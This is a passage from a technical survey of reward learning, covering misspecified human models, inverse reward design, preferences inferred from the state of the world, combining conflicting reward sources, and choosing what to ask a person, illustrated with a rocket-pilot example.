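A learner that assumes $\beta=1$ gets $p=1.4$, and one that assumes $\beta=0.1$ gets $p=8.0$. The designer has fixed the penalty for a turn, so all the error from a wrong $\beta$ goes into $p$. If the learner were inferring the whole reward, a wrong $\beta$ would only rescale it, which wouldn't change any plans. The learner can estimate $\beta$ by comparing how often the pilot chooses gentle trips of 12 and 13 turns, since these differ only in the stated reward.

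The learner can also be wrong about the pilot's options. A pilot who learned to fly on a rocket capped at ±1 and doesn't know that this one can do more will fly gently even if they don't mind discomfort. Skalse and Abate cite work showing that mistakes about a person's options can be catastrophic. They also cite an experimental study in which a wrong model caused large errors in the inferred reward and a more accurate model reduced them.

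The designer could also try to influence people to express their preferences in a way that matches the learner's model, instead of changing the model. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2026) reports studies on whether this is possible.

### People with false beliefs

The fearful pilot's behaviour depends on a belief as well as a reward. Suppose the pilot doesn't mind discomfort but thinks that each acceleration of ±2 might destroy the rocket, at a penalty of 1,000. Believing the risk is about 1 in 1,500 is enough to make the gentle trip look best. The learner sees the same trip whether the pilot holds this belief or has a discomfort penalty of 2/3.

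*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey from August 2026, covers the general problem of inferring rewards, beliefs and the discount factor together. Behaviour alone doesn't determine all three. In the earlier example with 10 states and 5 actions, the policy provided too few numbers to determine even the reward. Beliefs about the outcomes of each action add 450 unknowns, and the discount factor adds one more.

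Economists usually rely on assumptions to tell an unstated preference from a mistake. One is rational expectations, the assumption that people's beliefs match the true probabilities, which the learner can estimate from data. Economists often also assume they know the discount factor. They then need either a reward formula with few parameters or an "anchor action" whose reward they know in every state.

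The rocket's stated reward might give the learner a fixed reference point. If coasting earns only the stated reward, and the pilot discounts the future and acts partly at random, the pilot's policy determines the reward for every other action. This also removes the ambiguity from reward shaping. But if coasting also makes the passenger ill, the inferred rewards will be wrong while still fitting the pilot's behaviour perfectly. Assuming rational expectations, meaning that the pilot's beliefs about the rocket are correct, can mislead the learner in the same way. Since the rocket is actually safe, the learner would attribute the fearful pilot's caution to discomfort.

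When the reward is known, a learner can instead infer a person's beliefs from their choices. The survey describes a study of professional tennis players that assigns a reward of 1 to winning the game and 0 to losing. With some restrictions on the form of the beliefs, where the players choose to serve reveals how they think each serve affects their chance of winning.

### Learning without an optimal demonstrator

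A less skilled demonstrator can narrow the set of feasible rewards if an optimal one is also available. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, May 2026) removed the need for the optimal demonstrator. The learner still needs a stated limit on how far each demonstrator falls short of optimal, and it keeps every reward under which all the demonstrators stay within their limits.

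Suppose the learner sees only two pilots, the earlier one, who took nine turns with five accelerations of ±2, and another who flies gently but takes 20 turns. The examiner's limit of 50 on the first pilot's shortfall still implies that $p\le10.6$. If the examiner also limits the second pilot's shortfall to 8, the best trip must cost at least 12, so $p\ge2/3$. For every $p$ in this range, the gentle 12-turn trip is optimal, although neither pilot flew it.

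The limits must not exclude the true reward. If the examiner had declared a limit of 40 for the first pilot, whose true shortfall is 47, the learner would conclude that $p\le8.6$ without any sign of the error. Overly loose limits do less harm, but the learner learns less from them. With a limit of 9 for the dawdling pilot, $p$ could be as low as 0.4, and the nine-turn trip might then be best.

Kim and colleagues prove two guarantees under this assumption. The first is that the error is small if some mixture of the demonstrators behaves almost optimally and has a small declared shortfall. The second holds even when all the demonstrators are poor, as in the rocket example, if they cover enough different behaviour and the relevant limits are nearly exact. Kim and colleagues also construct cases where two standard methods, one based on random choice and one on rankings, keep a fixed error while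 the bound from the first guarantee becomes as small as desired.

### Learning from someone who is still learning

An observer may learn little about what a novice pilot wants from the pilot's early trips. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (May 2026), Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues study what an observer can infer while the person is still improving. The observer sees the person's actions but not the rewards they receive.

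One version assumes only that the person's average loss per step shrinks to zero. The observer can then predict good actions by assuming that the best action in each state is the one the person last took there. With a single state, the total loss from these predictions is at most 1 more than the limit on the person's own loss. But no method can guarantee to recover how much better one action is than another. For example, a pilot who gradually settles on the gentle trip could have almost any discomfort penalty above 2/3.

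The second version assumes more, namely that the person chooses partly at random, with a known $\beta$, and that their estimates of the rewards approach the true ones quickly enough. The observer can now recover the reward values themselves by finding rewards that would make a person choose each action as often as this person has so far. The observer also needs to know the sum of the rewards, since adding a constant to all of them doesn't change the choice probabilities. Abdel Sadek and colleagues conjecture that a faster method exists for predicting the person's eventual choice probabilities, with a total error that grows no faster than $\sqrt T$ over $T$ steps.

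Both versions require the person to keep improving. If a pilot settles into a bad habit and never corrects it, the simple rule will predict the habit indefinitely.

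## How should a learner act while part of the reward is unknown?

A learner may have to fly a rocket before it has learned how much discomfort matters in the reward. Until then, it can act cautiously and ask people what they want. Both work better if the learner tracks which parts of the reward are still uncertain.

### Reading the stated reward as evidence

Most of the methods so far assume that the stated part of the reward is correct. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) instead treats the stated reward as evidence of what its designers want. Designers usually adjust a reward until it produces good behaviour in the environments where they test it, so it is good evidence of what they want in those environments but weak evidence elsewhere.

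In one example, a designer wants a robot to reach a target quickly while staying off the grass. The designer expects only grass and dirt, so the reward has no penalty for lava, and a robot that takes it literally will drive through any lava it meets. But a reward that penalised lava would have produced the same behaviour in the lava-free test environment, so the robot has no reason to think the designer is indifferent to lava.

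Let $\tilde w$ be the stated weights, $\tilde M$ the test environment and $w^*$ the true weights. Inverse Reward Design (IRD) assumes that

$$P(\tilde w\mid w^*,\tilde M)\propto \exp\big(\beta\,w^*\cdot\tilde\phi\big)$$

where $\tilde\phi$ is the feature expectations of a robot that plans with $\tilde w$ in $\tilde M$, and $\beta$ measures how good the designer is at choosing rewards. Bayes' rule turns this into a distribution over the true weights:

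$$P(w\mid\tilde w,\tilde M)\propto\frac{\exp(\beta\,w\cdot\tilde\phi)}{Z(w)}\,P(w)$$

Here $Z(w)$ adds up the same exponential over every reward the designer could have written.

Suppose the rocket's designer had only two rewards to choose from, one with just the time penalty and one that also heavily penalises accelerations of ±2. If the rocket's acceleration is capped at ±1, both rewards produce the gentle trip. The designer is equally likely to choose either one whatever the discomfort penalty $p$ is, so the learner can infer nothing about $p$ from the choice.

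On a rocket capped at ±2, the time penalty alone produces a nine-turn trip with a total penalty of at least $9+5p$, while the other reward produces the gentle trip, with a total penalty of 12. At $\beta=1$, a designer with $p=0$ would choose the time penalty alone 95% of the time, and one with $p=10$ would almost never choose it. Stating only the time penalty is now strong evidence that discomfort doesn't matter. The learner can draw this conclusion only if it knows where the designer tested the reward and the designer looked at the results.

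Computing $Z(w)$ exactly would require solving a planning problem for every possible reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues approximate it either by sampling rewards or by reducing the problem to inverse reinforcement learning. In the second method, the robot computes how the stated reward would make it behave in the test environment, then proceeds as if it had seen $\beta$ expert demonstrations of that behaviour.

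### Planning for the worst case

A robot that maximises its expected reward gains no caution from this distribution, because with a linear reward it simply plans with the average weights. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead draw a sample of weights and choose the trajectory with the best worst case:

$$\xi^*=\arg\max_\xi\;\min_{w}\;w\cdot\phi(\xi)$$

If the designer tested the rocket only at ±1, the sampled values of $p$ might range from 0 to 20. The total penalty for the nine-turn trip could then be as high as 109, while the total for the gentle trip is always 12, so the learner chooses the gentle trip.

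A weakness of this rule is that its choice depends on where each feature's zero is set. Suppose the learner counts uncomfortable accelerations relative to the five on the nine-turn trip. That trip now has a count of 0 and a cost of 9, whatever $p$ is. The gentle trip has a count of −5 and a cost of $12-5p$, which is 12 at worst. The learner now picks the nine-turn trip, although its beliefs have not changed.

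Rewards therefore need a reference point. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried several and found that the average features from the test environment worked best, though they expect the best choice to vary with the situation. For the rocket tested at ±1, these averages come from the gentle trip, and using them as the reference point gives the right answer.

They tested IRD on grid maps where lava covered 5% of the cells, and measured how often the robot entered it:

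- **The robot has a feature for lava, but the tests never included any.** It avoided the lava.
- **Two sensors agree in the tests but not afterwards.** Lava looks like the target to one sensor and like grass to the other. The robot went to the cells that both sensors identified as the target.
- **The robot has no feature for lava, only 50 raw measurements of each cell.** The designer fitted a reward to examples of dirt, grass and target. The robot still avoided lava nearly as well as in the simpler tests, because rewards that implicitly penalise lava's unusual measurements fit the evidence as well as the stated one.
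- **A classifier first labels each cell as dirt, grass or target.** Every method did much worse here, since the classifier was fairly likely to label at least one lava cell as the target.

### Writing one reward for each environment

If a stated reward is only evidence about the true reward, a designer can supply several that disagree. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018) let people write a separate reward for each test environment. Writing a single reward for all of them can take many rounds of adjustment, because a change that fixes one environment often breaks another. The learner multiplies the IRD likelihoods of the separate rewards to get one distribution over the true reward, then plans with the average reward under that distribution.

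Thirty people used sliders to set the weights of both separate rewards and a single reward for five grid worlds, and another 60 did the same for a robot arm moving near a person and a vase. On average, separate rewards took 51.4% less time, scored 84.6% higher for ease of use and lost 69.8% less reward in new environments. Some of that gain might have come from treating the rewards as evidence rather than from designing them separately, so Ratner and colleagues also applied IRD to the single rewards. This helped, but the separate rewards still did better.

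The advantage of separate rewards was clearest when each grid world contained three or four of the five terrain types. The task was easy in both conditions with two types, and the designer had to weigh all the types at once in both conditions with five. Separate rewards saved time with five environments but not significantly with three, seven or nine.

The participants saw the trajectory they were supposed to produce, so the studies tested whether people can turn a known behaviour into numbers, not whether they remember everything that matters. A designer who doesn't think of comfort will leave it out of the reward for every track.

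In *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah et al., 2018), the learner chooses which set of reward functions to show the designer, who picks the best one. The designer's answers also reveal preferences between behaviours that are all flawed. This method substantially outperformed plain inverse reward design in new environments.

### What the state of a room reveals

A learner can get some evidence about the omitted part of the reward before anyone writes a reward function or gives a demonstration. Before a robot arrives, people have usually been acting in the environment, so its state already reflects what they want. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) infer a reward from that state alone in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*.

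Suppose a person who didn't care about a vase would knock it over on one walk in five. After ten walks, it would still be standing only 11% of the time, so an intact vase is about 9 times as likely if the person is careful than if they don't care. After 20 walks, it is 87 times as likely.

The algorithm, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past (RLSP), does this for every feature at once. It looks for the weights $\theta$ that make the observed state $s_0$ most probable, adding up all the histories that could have led there:

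$$p(s_0\mid\theta)=\sum_{\text{histories ending in }s_0}p(\text{history}\mid\theta)$$

The robot then maximises a weighted sum of the inferred and stated rewards. The table compares RLSP with the stated reward alone and with a method that penalises any action that makes other states harder to reach.

| What the robot finds | What it should do | Stated reward alone | Penalty for lost options | RLSP |
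|---|---|---|---|---|
| An intact vase on the way to a door | Walk around it | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| A toy train running on its track | Avoid stepping on it | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Two apples in a basket near some trees | Pick more apples | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| A running train and one of two batteries gone | Use the other battery to keep the train going | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
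| An intact vase far from the person's usual route | Walk around it | Fails | Succeeds | Fails |

RLSP fails in the last case because the vase would have survived whether or not the person cared. The same is true of the dice on the rocket's windshield, even after hundreds of flights. Less information can help here. When the robot wasn't given the person's starting position, it considered routes that would have broken the vase, inferred that the person had avoided them, and walked around the vase.

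The robot also needs a rough idea of how long people have been there. If it overestimates this, it still learns what to avoid, but it undervalues the apples, since someone who picked only two in 100 steps can't have wanted them much. And RLSP wouldn't infer that people value good conditions they didn't create, such as oxygen in the atmosphere.

These tests used small grids with known rules and hand-written features. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) replaced the rules and features with learned models, and its algorithm reproduced particular skills of simulated robots from a single observed state.

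### When the sources conflict

A reward inferred from the state of a room can conflict with a stated reward, because the inferred reward tends to favour leaving things as they are, while the stated one usually calls for some change. Demonstrations can conflict with a stated reward too. Suppose the designer states a penalty of 0.1 for each acceleration of ±2, but the pilots fly gently, which implies a penalty of at least 2/3. At least one source must be wrong. Multiplying the two likelihoods doesn't resolve the conflict, because every penalty value is very improbable under one source or the other, and the result depends on details of the models that aren't reliable enough to settle the question.

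Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, want the learner to retreat to a broader distribution over rewards. They ask four things of it:

- **It should cover mixtures of the two sources.** One source may be right about time and the other about comfort, so the distribution should include every reward that takes each weight from either source.
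- **It should cover intermediate trade-offs.** If one source implies that a traveller wants the cheapest flight (\$1 and nine hours) and the other the fastest (\$9 and one hour), the traveller might want the one that costs \$2 and takes five hours.
- **It should keep what the sources agree on.** If both lead to the same behaviour, so should most of the rewards in the distribution.
- **It should be balanced.** Neither source's behaviour should dominate because its numbers happen to be larger.

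Their method, Multitask Inverse Reward Design (MIRD), draws each reward in the distribution as follows:

1. Choose a random proportion $b$.
2. Simulate a set of trajectories, using the first source's reward with probability $b$ for each one and the second's otherwise.
3. Run inverse reinforcement learning on the whole set, and keep the reward it finds.

Every reward found this way provably leads to feature expectations on the line between those of the two sources. If both sources lead to the same amount of some feature, so does every reward in the distribution. The true return is also never lower than that of the worse source, but this guarantee is weak if that source is very bad.

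The same property rules out compromises. If one source leads to a nine-turn trip and the other to the gentle one, no reward in the distribution leads to the ten-turn trip, because its turns and accelerations don't lie on the line between those of the other two. A variant, MIRD-IF, takes each feature's weight from one source or the other before it simulates the trajectories.

| Method | Covers mixtures of weights | Covers intermediate trade-offs | Keeps what the sources agree on | Balanced |
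|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add the two rewards | No | No | Only if their whole behaviour matches | No |
| Gaussian around their average | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| MIRD | No | No | Yes, feature by feature | Yes |
| MIRD-IF | Yes | Yes | Only if all the mixtures behave alike | Yes |

No method can satisfy all four in full, as a cooking test shows. An agent can turn flour into pasta, or into dough and then into cake or toast. One reward source assigns 3 to cake and 0 to toast, the other does the reverse, and both assign 1 to pasta. If people do want cake or toast, the agent should make dough and wait. But cake and toast are each worth nothing under one of the sources, so both might be worthless, in which case the agent should save the flour for pasta. The agent makes dough under MIRD and saves the flour under MIRD-IF. The choice between the methods depends on how far the designer trusts behaviour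 that scores best under both sources.

The agent in this test chooses the action $a$ that maximises

$$Q(s,a)-\lambda\,E_r\big[\max\big(Q_r(s,\varnothing)-Q_r(s,a),\,0\big)\big]$$

where $Q$ is the expected return averaged over the possible rewards, $Q_r$ is the expected return under reward $r$, and $\varnothing$ means doing nothing. The second term measures how much the action reduces what the agent could still achieve under each reward. Earlier methods subtracted a similar term from the reward itself, which discourages any plan with an irreversible step in it. Krasheninnikov and colleagues apply it only when the agent picks its next action, so the agent can start such a plan and pause before the step it can't undo.

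### Choosing when the data cannot decide

With a distribution over rewards, a learner can weigh one possibility against another. Often it has only the feasible set, which doesn't rank the rewards in it. Lazzati and Metelli propose choosing the option $x$ whose largest possible loss is smallest:

$$x^*=\arg\min_{x}\;\max_{r\in\mathcal R}\;L(r,x)$$

Here $\mathcal R$ is the feasible set and $L(r,x)$ is the loss from choosing $x$ if $r$ is the true reward. In planning, the loss is the best policy's return under $r$ minus the chosen policy's return under $r$. Measuring each option against the best one also removes the problem with reference points, since moving a feature's zero changes both returns equally.

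After watching the 36-square trip, the learner knows only that $p\ge2/3$. If the station is then 35 squares away, the gentle trip has a reward of $-12$ and the 11-turn trip has a reward of $-(11+p)$. The gentle trip can be worse by at most 1/3, but the 11-turn trip can be worse by any amount, so the learner flies gently. Earlier, a learner that had settled on $p=0.7$ took the 11-turn trip and lost 9.

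The size of the worst loss is useful in itself. Lazzati and Metelli's algorithm, Rob-ReL, was used in an experiment to estimate how strongly a person prefers one policy to another, given six pieces of feedback. It finds the smallest and largest differences in return that the feasible rewards allow, which are −0.62 and 1.02. Its estimate is the midpoint, 0.2, which can be wrong by at most 0.82, whereas an estimate from an arbitrary feasible reward could be wrong by as much as 1.64. The true difference was 0.39, so the estimate was fairly good. But the range includes zero, so the feedback wasn't enough to determine which policy the person preferred.

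In such cases no choice is safe enough, and the learner needs more information. On an urgent flight over 36 squares with a time penalty of 30 per turn, a learner that knows only $p\ge2/3$ flies gently, for a total penalty of 360. This could be 87 more than necessary, but the possible loss on any faster trip is unlimited. If the learner asks whether the passenger would prefer the nine-turn trip with five accelerations of ±2 to the gentle one, and the passenger says yes, then $270+5p\le360$, so $p$ is at most 18. The learner switches to the nine-turn trip, and its largest possible loss falls to 6.

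### Finding what the teacher neglected

That question was easy to choose because only one weight was missing. With many features, the learner must first work out which ones to ask about. *Robots That Know What to Ask* considers a person who teaches a robot arm to carry coffee. The person concentrates on keeping the cup upright, and the arm passes a laptop at varying distances. The robot can't tell whether the person doesn't care about the laptop or was too busy with the cup to show a preference.

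The model gives each feature its own level of attention, $\beta_i$:

$$P(\tau\mid\theta,\beta)\propto\exp\Big(\sum_i\beta_i\,\theta_i\,\phi_i(\tau)\Big)$$

The attention $\beta_i$ and the weight $\theta_i$ appear only as a product, so a neglected feature and an unimportant one produce the same demonstrations.

The robot can estimate which features the teacher neglected, because features the teacher attends to vary little between demonstrations. It compares each feature's variance with the variance simulated teachers produce when they attend to the feature and when they ignore it, then picks the most probable set of neglected features. Irrelevant features also vary a lot, so a language model first removes those that a typical person wouldn't care about.

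The robot then names the neglected features and asks for more demonstrations. In a study with 12 people, this raised the learned reward's score by 0.021 on a scale from 0 to 1. The score fell by 0.018 when the robot asked without guidance and by 0.016 when it showed its current behaviour instead. Most of the benefit seems to come from the robot knowing what people were attending to, which lets it weight the new demonstrations correctly. When all three conditions used the same weighting, the differences were no longer significant.

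### Asking about neglected features

In *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), the robot asks for comparisons rather than more demonstrations, which would put the work back on someone who has already struggled to show what they want. Reward repair also learns from comparisons, but it draws one trajectory in each pair from a reference policy, while this method chooses pairs for the information they can provide.

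The robot starts with the rewards that the demonstrations make plausible and summarises them as a Gaussian distribution. It then edits the distribution according to the type of feature:

| Type of feature | What the robot assumes about its weight |
|---|---|
| Well taught | Keeps what the demonstrations suggest |
| Neglected | Discards what the demonstrations suggest, so that all values are equally likely |
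| Irrelevant | Probably close to zero, more firmly if more of ten language-model answers call it irrelevant |

The robot uses the edited distribution as its prior when it starts asking questions. For each question, it picks the pair of trajectories whose comparison should reveal the most about the weights. Nearly all the remaining uncertainty concerns the neglected features, so the pairs differ mainly in those. The robot also tells the person which features it is unsure about and asks them to focus on these.

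Discarding evidence can help because demonstrations that ignore a feature may accidentally suggest the wrong weight for it. The standard method treats that weight as informative, so its first questions go to correcting the error.

Merker and colleagues tested the prior on two simulated robot-arm tasks. Each task had four relevant features and four distractors, and the simulated teacher neglected one or two of the relevant ones. Over all 20 combinations, the new prior scored 13.0% higher than the standard method after five questions and 11.3% higher after ten. The largest gain, 30.8%, came after four questions, when the teacher had neglected both the distance to a person and whether a sharp utensil pointed at them. Editing only the irrelevant features helped less. When the robot mistook a well-taught feature for a neglected one, it discarded good evidence and needed several questions to recover.

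The explanations worked less well in simulation. With one neglected feature, they helped at first, but the score then declined. The simulated person took the instruction literally and ignored everything else, so its answers gave no information about trade-offs. A passenger told to think only about comfort would prefer a gentle trip to the nine-turn one even if the gentle trip took 100 turns. The learner would find out that discomfort is bad, but not how many extra turns are worth taking to avoid it. Merker and colleagues suggest widening the person's focus as the answers come in, but leave the details to future work.

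Real people did better with explanations. Twelve participants each answered ten questions on two coffee-carrying tasks under four conditions.

| Prior | Explanation | Workload (0–100) | Average rank (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | No | 24.7 | 2.75 |
| New | No | 25.1 | 3.00 |
| Standard | Yes | 17.6 | 2.17 |
| New | Yes | 17.2 | 2.08 |

The new prior and the explanations each improved the learned reward significantly, by similar amounts, and each helped more when combined with the other. Explanations also made the questions easier to answer and their purpose clearer. The differences in rank were not significant. Some participants disliked having to concentrate on one feature, and one participant wasn't sure how much priority to give that feature over the others.

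Comparisons were much less tiring than demonstrations. Participants rated the physical demand of comparisons at 3.8 out of 100, compared with 31.7 in the earlier study, where people guided the arm by hand. Overall workload was also lower, but not significantly.

The robot in this study always knew which feature the teacher had neglected, because the researchers supplied the correct sorting. The gains from asking good questions would probably be smaller if the robot had to identify the neglected feature itself.

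### Too cautious to act, or unable to ask

This caution could stop the learner from doing anything useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that a robot planning for the worst case avoids unfamiliar good things, such as a giant pot of gold, as well as bad ones. MIRD's agent sometimes did nothing when it should have made dough. Doing nothing can also be unsafe, for example if a rocket waits for perfect information and leaves its passenger in space.

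Pausing only before irreversible steps avoids much of this loss, and a well-chosen question can avoid more, as it does on the urgent flight. The timing of questions also matters. Krasheninnikov and colleagues point out that people don't want a household robot to settle how the walls should look before it bakes a cake. If nobody is available to answer, some loss remains. On the urgent flight, the cautious learner's gentle trip scores 40 less than the nine-turn trip under the true reward, and the learner cannot discover this without more evidence.

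The other objection is harder to answer. A learner can only ask about features on its list, and a language model that filters the list by what a typical person wants might well remove the dice on the windshield. The variance test may also miss features that never come up in the demonstrations. No pilot accelerates by ±3, so that feature doesn't vary, and the test would presumably classify it as well taught.

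Caution can sometimes prevent harm that asking questions would miss. In the lava experiment with raw measurements, the robot avoided a terrain that nobody had named because the terrain's measurements looked unfamiliar. But this works only if whatever was omitted affects the measurements. One faster, nine-turn trip has velocities of 0, 2, 4, 6, 6, 6, 6, 4 and 2, all of which also occur in the gentle trip. A learner that checks only for unfamiliar velocities would find nothing unusual about the faster trip, and would put the passenger through six uncomfortable accelerations.
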